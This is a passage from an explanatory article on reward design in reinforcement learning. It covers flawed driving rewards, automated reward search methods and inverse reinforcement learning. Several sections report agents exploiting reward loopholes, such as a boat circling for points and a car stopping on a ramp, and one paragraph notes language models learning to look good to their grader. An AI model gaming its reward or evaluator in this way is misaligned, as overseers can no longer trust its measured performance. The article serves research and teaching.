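Published rewards have the same fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which first appeared in 2021, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the returns for an imaginary car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return.

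Knox's slides include a driving reward that Min and colleagues published in 2019. It gives up to 1 per step for speed, with the maximum at 80 km/h, and deducts 10 for a collision. Ten steps at 80 km/h are therefore enough to offset the penalty for a crash.

The other two rewards put the drives in the right order, so the review asked how much risk they would tolerate. It looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

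$$G_{parked} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

Isele and colleagues (2018) wrote one of these two rewards, for crossing an intersection. It pays 1 for getting across, deducts 10 for a collision and deducts 0.01 for each step. Leaving out the small step cost, p is 10/11. A car that crashes less than once in 11 attempts therefore gets a higher expected return than a car that never sets off. Knox and his co-authors converted such figures into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident data. By their estimate, even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. (The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game.)

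These comparisons belong to a set of eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
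| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case, a car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing terms | The formula omits something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
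| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

Raising the crash penalty to a realistic level may teach an untrained agent never to move, because it crashes constantly when it drives. Knox and his co-authors accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small early penalty is then temporary shaping, and the final reward still describes the task.

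They object to changing the definition of a task because it is hard for an agent, but they don't reject trial and error altogether. A designer can reasonably use it to tune a separate shaping function, or revise the reward after watching an agent and realising that the original idea of the task was wrong.

### Help with the comparison

Two follow-up studies tried to give designers better feedback than a video of the trained agent. Both use a score that measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a domain expert's preferences. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between rewards for Hungry–Thirsty with different kinds of assistance, including the score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) argues that choosing between two finished rewards in a small grid is quite different from real reward design. In its study, 11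 practitioners tuned the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Six saw the score alongside the returns of sample landings, and the other five saw only the returns. Groups of that size can reveal only a large effect, and neither study repeats the 2023 measurements of overfitting.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) tries to replace guesswork with a workflow that derives measurable outcomes from the task description, selects a set of terms that covers them without redundancy, and narrows down the weights by asking a person to compare outcomes. This order is sensible because the designer decides what to measure before seeing any agent fail. But the workflow still depends on someone identifying the right outcomes at the start.

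### Stronger agents find more loopholes

A reward can seem to work with one agent and fail with a more capable one. The best-known example of a loophole comes from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent never finished the race. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and timed its turns to hit them as they returned. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

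DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI, its researchers didn't design one. They used the game's own score and assumed that it reflected the aim of finishing the race. Fifteen of the 24 practitioners in the 2023 survey had also started from someone else's reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the effect of capability more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, or proxy, and scored them on a "true" reward that the researchers had also defined. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network.

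In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, while the proxy is higher for a faster average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars already on the highway no longer had to make room. The average speed rose because those cars far outnumbered the stopped one, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

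For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at some network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen the car merge and had little warning of the switch. Knox and his co-authors suspect that people usually train for longer after settling on a reward than while tuning it, so designers may well run into this problem.

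The kind of mistake seems to matter. Larger networks earned a lower true reward with only one of the four proxies that had the right quantities but the wrong weights, and with four of the five that measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the road. However, nine cases that the researchers constructed themselves aren't enough to establish a rule. One of the apparently harmless proxies, in Riverraid, also lowered the true reward when training went on for longer.

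In a different version of Riverraid, however, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks also got better game scores because they survived long enough to pass more checkpoints. In the insulin simulation, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but raised the cost by using more insulin, though a doctor might reasonably prefer the proxy to the true reward.

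Pan and colleagues also found that most of the proxies they checked had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, but agents still exploited some of them. A proxy can match what the designer wants for ordinary behaviour but fail on the unusual behaviour that earns the most proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with better answers early in training, but later the model learns to look good to whatever is grading it.

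### The case for writing rewards by hand

Despite these faults, a hand-written reward has the advantage that people can read it. Anyone can find the problem in Min and colleagues' driving reward by working through the formula on paper, which nobody could do with a reward stored in the weights of a neural network. This requires the full formula to be published, and for nine of the ten driving papers Knox and his co-authors had to write to the researchers for missing details. A person who knows the task can also put that knowledge directly into the formula, as 13 of the 24 practitioners in the survey did.

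Trial and error also catches some mistakes. The driving review found no catastrophic loopholes in published work and suggests that trial and error may be why. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward before publishing.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) credit hand-crafted rewards with successes such as four-legged robots that cross rough terrain, but they call the process of writing them slow and brittle. Their own method, in which a model writes the reward, beats human-written rewards on several benchmarks. One of those human-written rewards was for a humanoid robot that had to push a package gently to a target. In one of the paper's two accounts of how this reward failed, the robot reaches the package but doesn't complete the delivery. In the other, it delivers the package by kicking or throwing it.

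The clearest success for a hand-written reward comes from board games. Knox lists Go and chess among the large successes of reinforcement learning and gives the reward for such a game as 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, assuming no draws. The expected return is then the probability of winning, which is what the designer wants to maximise. The reward is sparse, but an untrained program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it has something to learn from. The designer doesn't have to decide what counts as winning, because the rules of the game define it.

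## How did choosing a reward become a search problem?

The volunteers in the Hungry–Thirsty study set four numbers by hand. Fourteen years earlier, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had a computer try thousands of combinations of the same four numbers and keep the one whose agents ate the most. They were more interested in evolution than in engineering. Animals seem to be born enjoying play and exploration as well as food, and they wanted to know which inborn rewards natural selection would favour. To find out, they had to define exactly what makes one reward function better than another.

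### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from 2010, gave the definition as a formula. With slightly different letters, it is

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(R),\, M \rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The history h is everything an agent observes and does in its lifetime. The fitness function F turns that history into one number, such as the amount of food eaten. M is an environment, for example one with the food in a particular corner, and P gives the probability of each environment the agent might be placed in. A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, and A(R) is that agent learning from the reward function R. The two expectations average the fitness over chance events within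 a lifetime and over the possible environments. 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, and R\* is the candidate with the highest average fitness.

For the robot arm and its cube, 𝓡 might contain every combination of weights on reaching, lifting and holding. A would be the training algorithm, P might vary where the cube starts, and F would be the share of attempts in which the arm holds the cube for two seconds.

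In the evolutionary experiments, F covers the agent's whole life, so early mistakes count. A reward that leads to perfect behaviour only in the last hour of a long life scores badly. An engineer who cares only about the finished policy can choose an F that measures only performance on the final test.

The formula contains two searches, one inside the other. In the inner one, an agent with a fixed reward looks for a good policy. The outer one looks for a good reward, and it has to run the inner search to judge each candidate. Singh, Lewis and Barto did this in the most direct way:

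1. Pick a candidate reward, a learning rate and a rate of random exploration.
2. Sample an environment, start a new agent in it, let the agent live out its life and record its fitness.
3. Repeat this in many environments and take the average.
4. Try other learning and exploration rates, and credit the candidate with its best average.
5. Move on to the next candidate.

One reward in 𝓡 is just the agent's fitness, given as the agent earns it. R\* can't do worse than that reward, because the search could always have picked it. Experiments are needed to find out whether R\* does better.

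### Thousands of rewards, one at a time

The search for Hungry–Thirsty covered 3,240 combinations of the four numbers, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] (both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither). Water adds nothing to fitness, yet under this reward a hungry agent gets 0.04 more when it isn't thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 worked well. Other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but rewarded this so heavily that the agents didn't eat enough.

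The small negative rewards matter too. Reward functions that gave a positive reward for food and 0 for everything else did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues think this is because the agents explored too little. The agents started with value estimates close to zero. If every hungry step gives a slightly negative reward, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it tries something new.

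Yet [0, 0, 1, 1], a reward of this type, performed best for some of the learners that Booth and colleagues later tested. The two results are compatible because the formula for R\* includes the learner, A, so a different learner can have a different R\*. The 2009 definition deliberately selects a reward to suit a particular learner, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting, so it is risky to reuse the winning reward elsewhere without running the search again.

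A second experiment placed two boxes in random corners of a 6 by 6 grid. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The search covered 54,000 candidate rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes.

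The winner paid well for eating, as one would expect. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 whenever a box was half-open, and slightly less than zero at other times, so the agent earned something just for opening boxes. Agents with the best purely food-based reward mostly loitered beside one box, waiting for it to close. Agents with the winning reward ran back and forth between both boxes and ate more. (The researchers had picked the 10% figure so that running would pay. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes usually takes less.)

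They then doubled the lifetime to 20,000 steps and left the boxes empty for the first half, so no agent could gain fitness during that time. The best reward still made opening boxes relatively attractive, with −0.01 for being hungry with a half-open box and −0.05 for the other hungry states. Its agents spent the foodless period learning where the boxes were and how to open them, and began eating at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the food-based reward had to learn all this after step 10,000. An observer would probably call the first group playful, though the search had selected only for food.

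### Why a limited agent can need a different reward

Suppose an agent stands at the left end of a corridor with food five cells to its right. It has a perfect map but can plan only three moves ahead. At each step, it adds up the rewards for every sequence of three moves and makes the first move of the best one. It earns 1 for entering the cell with the food and 0 for everything else, which is exactly what the designer cares about.

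No sequence of three moves reaches the food, so every sequence has a value of 0 and the agent moves at random until it comes within three cells of the food. With a wall behind the agent, this takes six steps on average, so the whole trip averages nine steps instead of five. If the food were 20 cells away, the trip would take about 309 steps instead of 20.

If we add a reward of 0.1 for entering a cell the agent hasn't visited recently and set γ to 0.9, moving right three times earns 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. Bumping into the wall first and then moving right twice earns only 0.171. The agent therefore walks right. After two steps the food is within range, and the reward of 1 then determines the agent's moves. An agent that could plan five moves ahead wouldn't need the extra reward.

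Potential-based shaping would also work here. A three-move plan has only three shaping terms, which add up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This sum includes the potential of the last cell, so the agent prefers plans that end in a cell with high potential. But the designer has to know where the food is to give nearby cells high potentials, while the reward for unvisited cells doesn't require knowing this.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured the effect in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The candidate rewards had the form

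$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

where φ_E is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second term is 0 for something the agent did one step ago and approaches 1 for something it hasn't done in a long time. The search looked for the best pair of weights, β_E and β_c.

In one experiment the agent could always see the worm, but planning a route to it could require looking up to eight steps ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis searched for a reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9 and compared the result with a plain reward of 1 per worm. At depth 0 both rewards produced random movement, and from depth 8 upwards the plain reward was optimal. At the depths in between, the reward found by search did much better. In some cases agents using it matched or beat agents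 that used the plain reward and planned two steps further. A good reward can therefore replace some computation. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. If so, searching for such a reward becomes less useful as agents improve.

The gap was far larger when the agent could see the worm only from the worm's own cell. The agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world was wrong. It learned the model from experience, assuming that its current observation contained everything relevant, so the model predicted worms wherever the agent had found them before. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms an agent ate in 10,000 steps.

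| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the plain reward, the agent usually got stuck at a corridor end where it had once eaten, and random movement did 56 times better. The best reward made the agent visit the corridors systematically, although its model was as wrong as before. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, an agent with the same weights ate about 65% as many worms as one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked.

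Potential-based shaping would not have helped this agent, because shaping preserves the best plan, and under the plain reward the best plan according to the agent's own model is to stay put. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that preserving the optimal policies is of limited use when the agent can't reach them.

### Genetic programming

Exhaustive search works only for small sets of candidates. If the four Hungry–Thirsty numbers could also depend on the agent's position in the 36-cell grid, the table would have 144 entries. Even with two possible values per entry, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ tables.

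In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used an evolutionary system called PushGP to search over computer programs instead of tables. Each program takes variables describing the state and returns a reward. PushGP starts with a population of random programs. Agents learn from each program's rewards in a sample of environments, and their average fitness becomes the program's score. The system then builds the next generation by copying high-scoring programs with random changes, or by splicing parts of two programs together, and tests the new programs the same way.

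Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward did better than the winner of the 2009 search. Niekum attributes this to the earlier search being limited to a fixed set of values, while evolution could also produce values in between. When he added the agent's x and y coordinates, the search lagged behind the one without them until about the tenth generation, but ended with a slightly better reward. Adding two or four irrelevant variables, which took random whole-number values from 0 to 4, slowed progress relatively little, so the search had apparently learned to ignore them.

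These early results came from a single tiny world, with at most a handful of variables. The later journal paper by Niekum, Barto and Spector, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), claims only that its experiments "demonstrate the possible scalability" of the method.

Genetic programming needs only a fitness score from the agent, so it works with any learner and any fitness function F. But a lifetime of 75,000 steps yields just one score. A low score doesn't show which part of the program caused the poor result, so the next change is a guess.

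### Gradient ascent during a single lifetime

The same year, Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* introduced Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), a method for improving the reward while the agent is using it. PGRD applies to planning agents like the one in the corridor. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the search adjusts the weights θ.

At each step:

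1. The agent plans d steps ahead with the current reward and gives every available action a score.
2. It chooses an action at random, with better odds for higher scores.
3. It receives the designer's own reward r, for instance 1 for a worm.
4. It calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of the action it chose, and adds the answer to a fading record z of earlier calculations.
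5. It changes the weights in proportion to r and z.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \mu(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, r_{t+1}\, z_{t+1}$$

where μ(a) is the probability of choosing action a, β sets how slowly the record fades and α is the step size. (The full algorithm can also shrink the weights slightly to keep them bounded.) When the agent eats a worm, the weights move in the direction that makes its recent choices more likely. When r is 0 they stay where they are.

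Step 4 is the difficult one, because a whole planning process lies between the reward and the action. The calculation turns out to resemble planning. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features φ, the gradient of an action's score is

$$\nabla_\theta Q_d(o,a) = \phi(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \nabla_\theta Q_{d-1}(o',b^*)$$

where o is the current observation, T is the agent's model of what it will observe next, and b\* is the action it plans to take then. At depth 0 the gradient is just φ(o,a). Written out in full, the formula gives the discounted total of the features that the agent expects to meet along its plan. So if a plan through rarely visited cells leads to a worm, the weight on rarely visited cells tends to rise.

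Sorg and his co-authors tested PGRD on a version of the worm grid in which every agent started with the plain reward. Agents that planned six steps ahead could find the worm from anywhere and gained nothing from changing their reward, but agents that planned less far ahead gained a great deal. When the reward had a separate weight for each observation-action pair (135 weights), agents of every planning depth approached the best possible rate of eating within 5,000 steps. When it had four features, including two for novelty, agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached that rate sooner, but those that planned fewer than three levelled off below it. A smaller set of candidate rewards is quicker to search but may not contain one that is good enough.

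In another experiment, the agents had a false map with no walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and agents that planned further ahead learned more slowly because they relied more on the map. All of them still reached the best rate eventually. Sorg and colleagues prove that, for any model, a sufficiently flexible reward lets a planner represent the same policies as an agent that doesn't plan. The method also improved performance on Acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip up using only a motor at the elbow. The agent had a perfect model of the arm but couldn't plan far enough ahead to find the best action.

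In principle, PGRD needs only one lifetime, while exhaustive search needs thousands. In the worm experiments, however, the researchers tested a range of values to choose α and β separately for each planning depth, which is also a search. Their convergence theorem guarantees only a stable point, typically a local optimum, where any small change to the weights makes performance worse but a very different reward might still be better.

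### Differentiating through the policy update

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the gradient approach to agents that learn a policy without planning. They point out that the agent in PGRD doesn't learn a policy. Only the reward changes, and a fixed planner turns it into behaviour. Their method, LIRPG, trains the policy and an added reward together.

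Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and η for those of the added, or intrinsic, reward. J^ex is the expected return from the task's own reward, and J^(ex+in) is the expected return from both rewards combined. First the policy takes a step towards more combined reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J^{ex+in}(\theta)$$

Then the intrinsic reward takes a step that would have made the new policy better at the task alone:

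$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\, \nabla_\eta J^{ex}(\theta')$$

J^ex doesn't contain η. The intrinsic reward affects it only through the first step, by changing where the policy ended up, so the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The first factor is the direction in which the new policy should move to do better at the task. The second is how the policy would have moved if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. For an ordinary policy-gradient update in which the two rewards count equally, the second factor is

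$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; \nabla_\eta G^{in}_t$$

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and G^in_t is the intrinsic return from step t onwards.

A choice between two buttons shows how this works. Button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 0. The agent presses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and receives an intrinsic reward of η for doing so. Both θ and η start at 0, so the agent initially presses each button half the time, and α is 1. The first update raises θ to θ′ = 0.25, which raises the probability of pressing A to about 56%. A slightly higher η would have raised θ′ by 0.25 times the increase in η, and a small rise in θ′ increases the probability of pressing A by about 0.246 times that rise. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.246 gives about 0.06, which is positive, so η goes up and the next policy update favours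 A more strongly.

The intrinsic reward only speeds up learning here, since the task already rewards A immediately. It helps more when the task's reward comes late, because η can reward an early action directly. Zheng, Oh and Singh added LIRPG to standard learners for Atari games and simulated robots, and it improved results on most of the tasks.

The calculation extends only one policy update ahead, so it can miss a reward whose benefits take many updates to appear. It also learns nothing until the agent first earns some reward from the task. The weighting method of Hu and colleagues, one version of which uses the same kind of calculation, has this second limitation too.

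### Evolving the weights of a familiar formula

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) returned to evolutionary search but with a much smaller set of candidates. Its system, AutoRL, keeps the reward formula people already use for a task and searches only for the weights. It treats them as hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training begins.

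The AutoRL experiments used four simulated robots. Walker2D is a pair of legs, and its reward has three terms: forward speed, a penalty for using the motors and a bonus for staying alive. Ant, which has four legs, and Humanoid add a penalty for impacts. HumanoidStandup has to get up off the floor, so its reward replaces speed with height over time. AutoRL searches for the weights on these terms, which are three or four numbers per robot. It trains a population of agents with different weights, scores each agent on the task's objective alone and uses the scores to find better weights.

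Faust and colleagues ran AutoRL with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. It improved on the baselines, with the biggest gains on the more complex tasks. This is consistent with hand-tuning getting harder as robots get more complicated. The simulated humanoid's state has 376 numbers, compared with 17 for the walker.

Testing each candidate reward requires a PPO run. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, a run took about 19.8 million simulated steps for Ant or Walker2D and 158.4 million for either humanoid task. A grid of seven values for each of four weights has 2,401 points, so testing them all on one humanoid task would take about 380 billion steps. Evolution helps by concentrating its runs near weights that have already done well.

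AutoRL can't add a missing term. If the formula for Walker2D has no term for jerky movement, the search can reduce jerkiness only as a side effect of another penalty. This limitation may matter less than it seems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that even when a language model can write any reward program, it mostly writes weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights.

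### What each kind of search costs

| Method | Rewards it searches | Information it needs | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Every table on a coarse grid of values | The fitness of each lifetime | A batch of lifetimes for every candidate |
| Genetic programming | Programs that use the state variables | The fitness of each lifetime | A batch of lifetimes for every program in every generation |
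| PGRD | Weights on chosen features | The designer's reward at each step and the gradient of the agent's planning | One lifetime, plus runs to choose the step size |
| LIRPG | The parameters of an added reward | The task's reward during training and the gradient of the policy update | One run, with more computation per update |
| AutoRL | Weights on three or four known terms | The task objective for each trained agent | One full run for every set of weights |

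The gradient methods use experience efficiently because each step indicates how to change every weight at once. A designer can give PGRD more features without needing more lifetimes to try them one by one. However, the designer must be able to differentiate through the agent's planning or learning, and must have a fitness signal that arrives throughout training. AutoRL could use a score that comes only from a final inspection of the finished robot, but PGRD and LIRPG could not use it without modification.

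The evolutionary methods don't need to know how the agent works internally. They also suit large computing clusters, because the candidate rewards in a generation are independent and agents can train on all of them at the same time. PGRD has to run in sequence, since it adjusts the reward step by step as its agent acts.

### Learning to propose better rewards

In genetic programming, the procedure that makes random changes doesn't improve over the course of the search. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, also train the model that proposes rewards. This small language model, with half a billion parameters, combines a few ready-made scores using weights and arithmetic, so its candidates are closer to AutoRL's than to arbitrary programs.

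The method, DERL, applies reinforcement learning twice. The proposer samples several reward formulas, and a separate policy trains under each. The success rate of each policy on a validation set, which it hasn't trained on, then serves as the proposer's reward. If v(φ) is the success rate under formula φ and π_ψ is the proposer, the update follows

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\big[v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi)\big]$$

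which makes the proposer more likely to produce formulas that trained good policies. Unlike LIRPG, DERL never differentiates through the policy's training, so it can use any measure of success. But every formula costs a training run.

One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text. The four ready-made scores measured whether the agent completed the task and the average quality of its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is g₁ + g₂(g₃/2) − g₄/3, where g₁ is completion and the others are the step scores in order. It gives 1.25 to a successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.

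Agents trained with the discovered reward succeeded 65.0% of the time on two types of task they had never trained on, compared with 56.3% for agents trained with a hand-designed reward for individual steps. A plain average of DERL's four scores gave only 30.5%, barely better than the 29.7% from rewarding completion alone, so most of the gain came from how the formula combined the scores. The improvement was much smaller in mathematics, where the discovered reward raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.1% to 60.5%, while averaging the scores lowered it to 54.9%. Cheng and colleagues report that, with equal computing time and the same set of candidates, the trained proposer beat both random search and language models that didn't learn from the trials.

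Researchers have also searched for A in the formula instead of R, by having a computer discover an agent's learning rule. The current version of the survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a discovered rule that outscored MuZero, a leading hand-designed system, across 57 Atari games. Without modification, the rule also outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. If Sorg, Singh and Lewis are right that special rewards mainly compensate for an agent's limits, better learning rules should reduce the benefit of searching for a reward.

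### What a person still has to supply

All of these searches take F as given. A program can easily count worms millions of times. A search over rewards for the robot arm would likewise need an automatic test for a successful hold. If that test let jerky lifts pass, a person tuning the reward by hand would probably notice them on video, but the search would not, because the test is its only information about what the designer wants.

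A person also chooses the set of candidates, which can matter just as much. The worm-hunting agent did well because its designers suspected novelty would help and included a novelty term in the formula. Without that term, the search could only have changed the reward for eating. The agent ate about one worm per lifetime when the reward for eating was 1, and 60 when it was zero. The search would probably have selected a reward of zero everywhere, and its results would not have shown that a term was missing.

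For many tasks, though, F is the harder part. Few people could write a formula for the comfort of a car journey, but most passengers could say which of two journeys was more comfortable.

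## Can a reward be inferred from people's choices?

Reward learning uses what people do, or which of two car journeys they prefer, as evidence about a reward that nobody has written down. Unlike a reward search, it can start without a fitness function.

To use a choice as evidence, the algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If people always picked the option with the highest reward, a single choice would rule out every reward function that ranks the options the other way. But people misjudge things and press the wrong key, so one choice shouldn't rule them all out. Every method of reward learning therefore contains a model of human error, even if it assumes that people make no errors.

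### Working backwards from good behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the usual reinforcement learning problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They started with a policy, assumed it was optimal, and asked which reward it was optimal for.

People's choices fit too many reward functions to identify one. Suppose an expert can be in room A or room B, and at each step she either stays or changes rooms. She always goes to B and stays there. Let x be the reward for a step in A and y the reward for a step in B. With discount factor γ, being in B is worth y/(1 − γ) under her policy, and being in A is worth x + γy/(1 − γ). The difference is y − x, so her policy is optimal whenever y ≥ x. For example, her behaviour fits (x, y) = (0, 1), (−5, −4), (3, 100) and (0, 0).

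The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, gives the condition for any finite set of states:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

R lists the reward of every state. P_{a₁} holds the probabilities of moving between states when the expert takes her usual action, a₁, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities for some other action, a. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the long-run value of each state under her policy. The condition therefore requires that no other action lead, on average, to more valuable states than hers does. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this condition.

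More demonstrations don't solve this, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, as Russell observed in 1998 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeat in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, an optimal expert's behaviour doesn't show whether her reward includes a potential-based shaping term.

Ng and Russell broke the tie with two rules of thumb. They capped the size of the rewards and preferred those under which the expert's action beats the next best one by a wide margin. They also preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the best reward efficiently. With a cap of 1 and no penalty on size, the margin rule gives −1 for room A and 1 for room B. But the implication that the expert dislikes A as much as she likes B comes from the rule, since nothing she did suggests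 it.

Usually there is no complete policy to work from, only some recorded episodes. For this case Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, and their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Choose weights that put the expert's return as far as possible above the returns of the policies collected so far. (The collection starts with one random policy.)
2. Train a new policy on those weights.
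3. Add it to the collection.

Each round includes a full training run, so this method has the same expensive inner loop as a reward search.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. An agent that matches the expert's average total for each feature then earns the same average return, whatever the weights. For example, if a car matches a human driver's average motorway miles and number of sharp turns, it earns the same average return under any weighted sum of those two counts.

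The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a third room opens, with a reward of 0. An agent trained on rewards of 0 and 1 stays in room B, but an agent trained on −5 and −4 leaves for the new room, even though both rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly.

### Drivers who don't take the best route

Real experts aren't optimal either. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of perfect choice with a probability for every path ζ:

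$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here f_ζ holds the path's feature totals, θ holds the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely. A path whose reward is higher by 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, so the reward can still be correct when a driver takes a slightly worse road. The method settles the ambiguity by choosing, among all the distributions that match the expert's average feature totals, the one that favors particular paths no more than the match requires.

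To fit the weights, the algorithm raises a feature's weight if the drivers' trips contain more of that feature on average than the model predicts, and lowers it if they contain less. It stops when the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. After fitting a weight for each count on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 72.4% when they assumed that drivers take the fastest route.

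An earlier model, which assigned probabilities to each turn instead of each whole route, got 77.3%. The gap is small, but the earlier model can produce the wrong reward because it misrepresents how people choose. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. If drivers in fact used all three equally often, fitting the model to their choices would give the separate route a lower reward than the other two.

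### Comparing clips

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Steering a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip is hard, but most people can recognise a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.

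The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. For clips σ¹ and σ², and an estimated reward r̂, it gives

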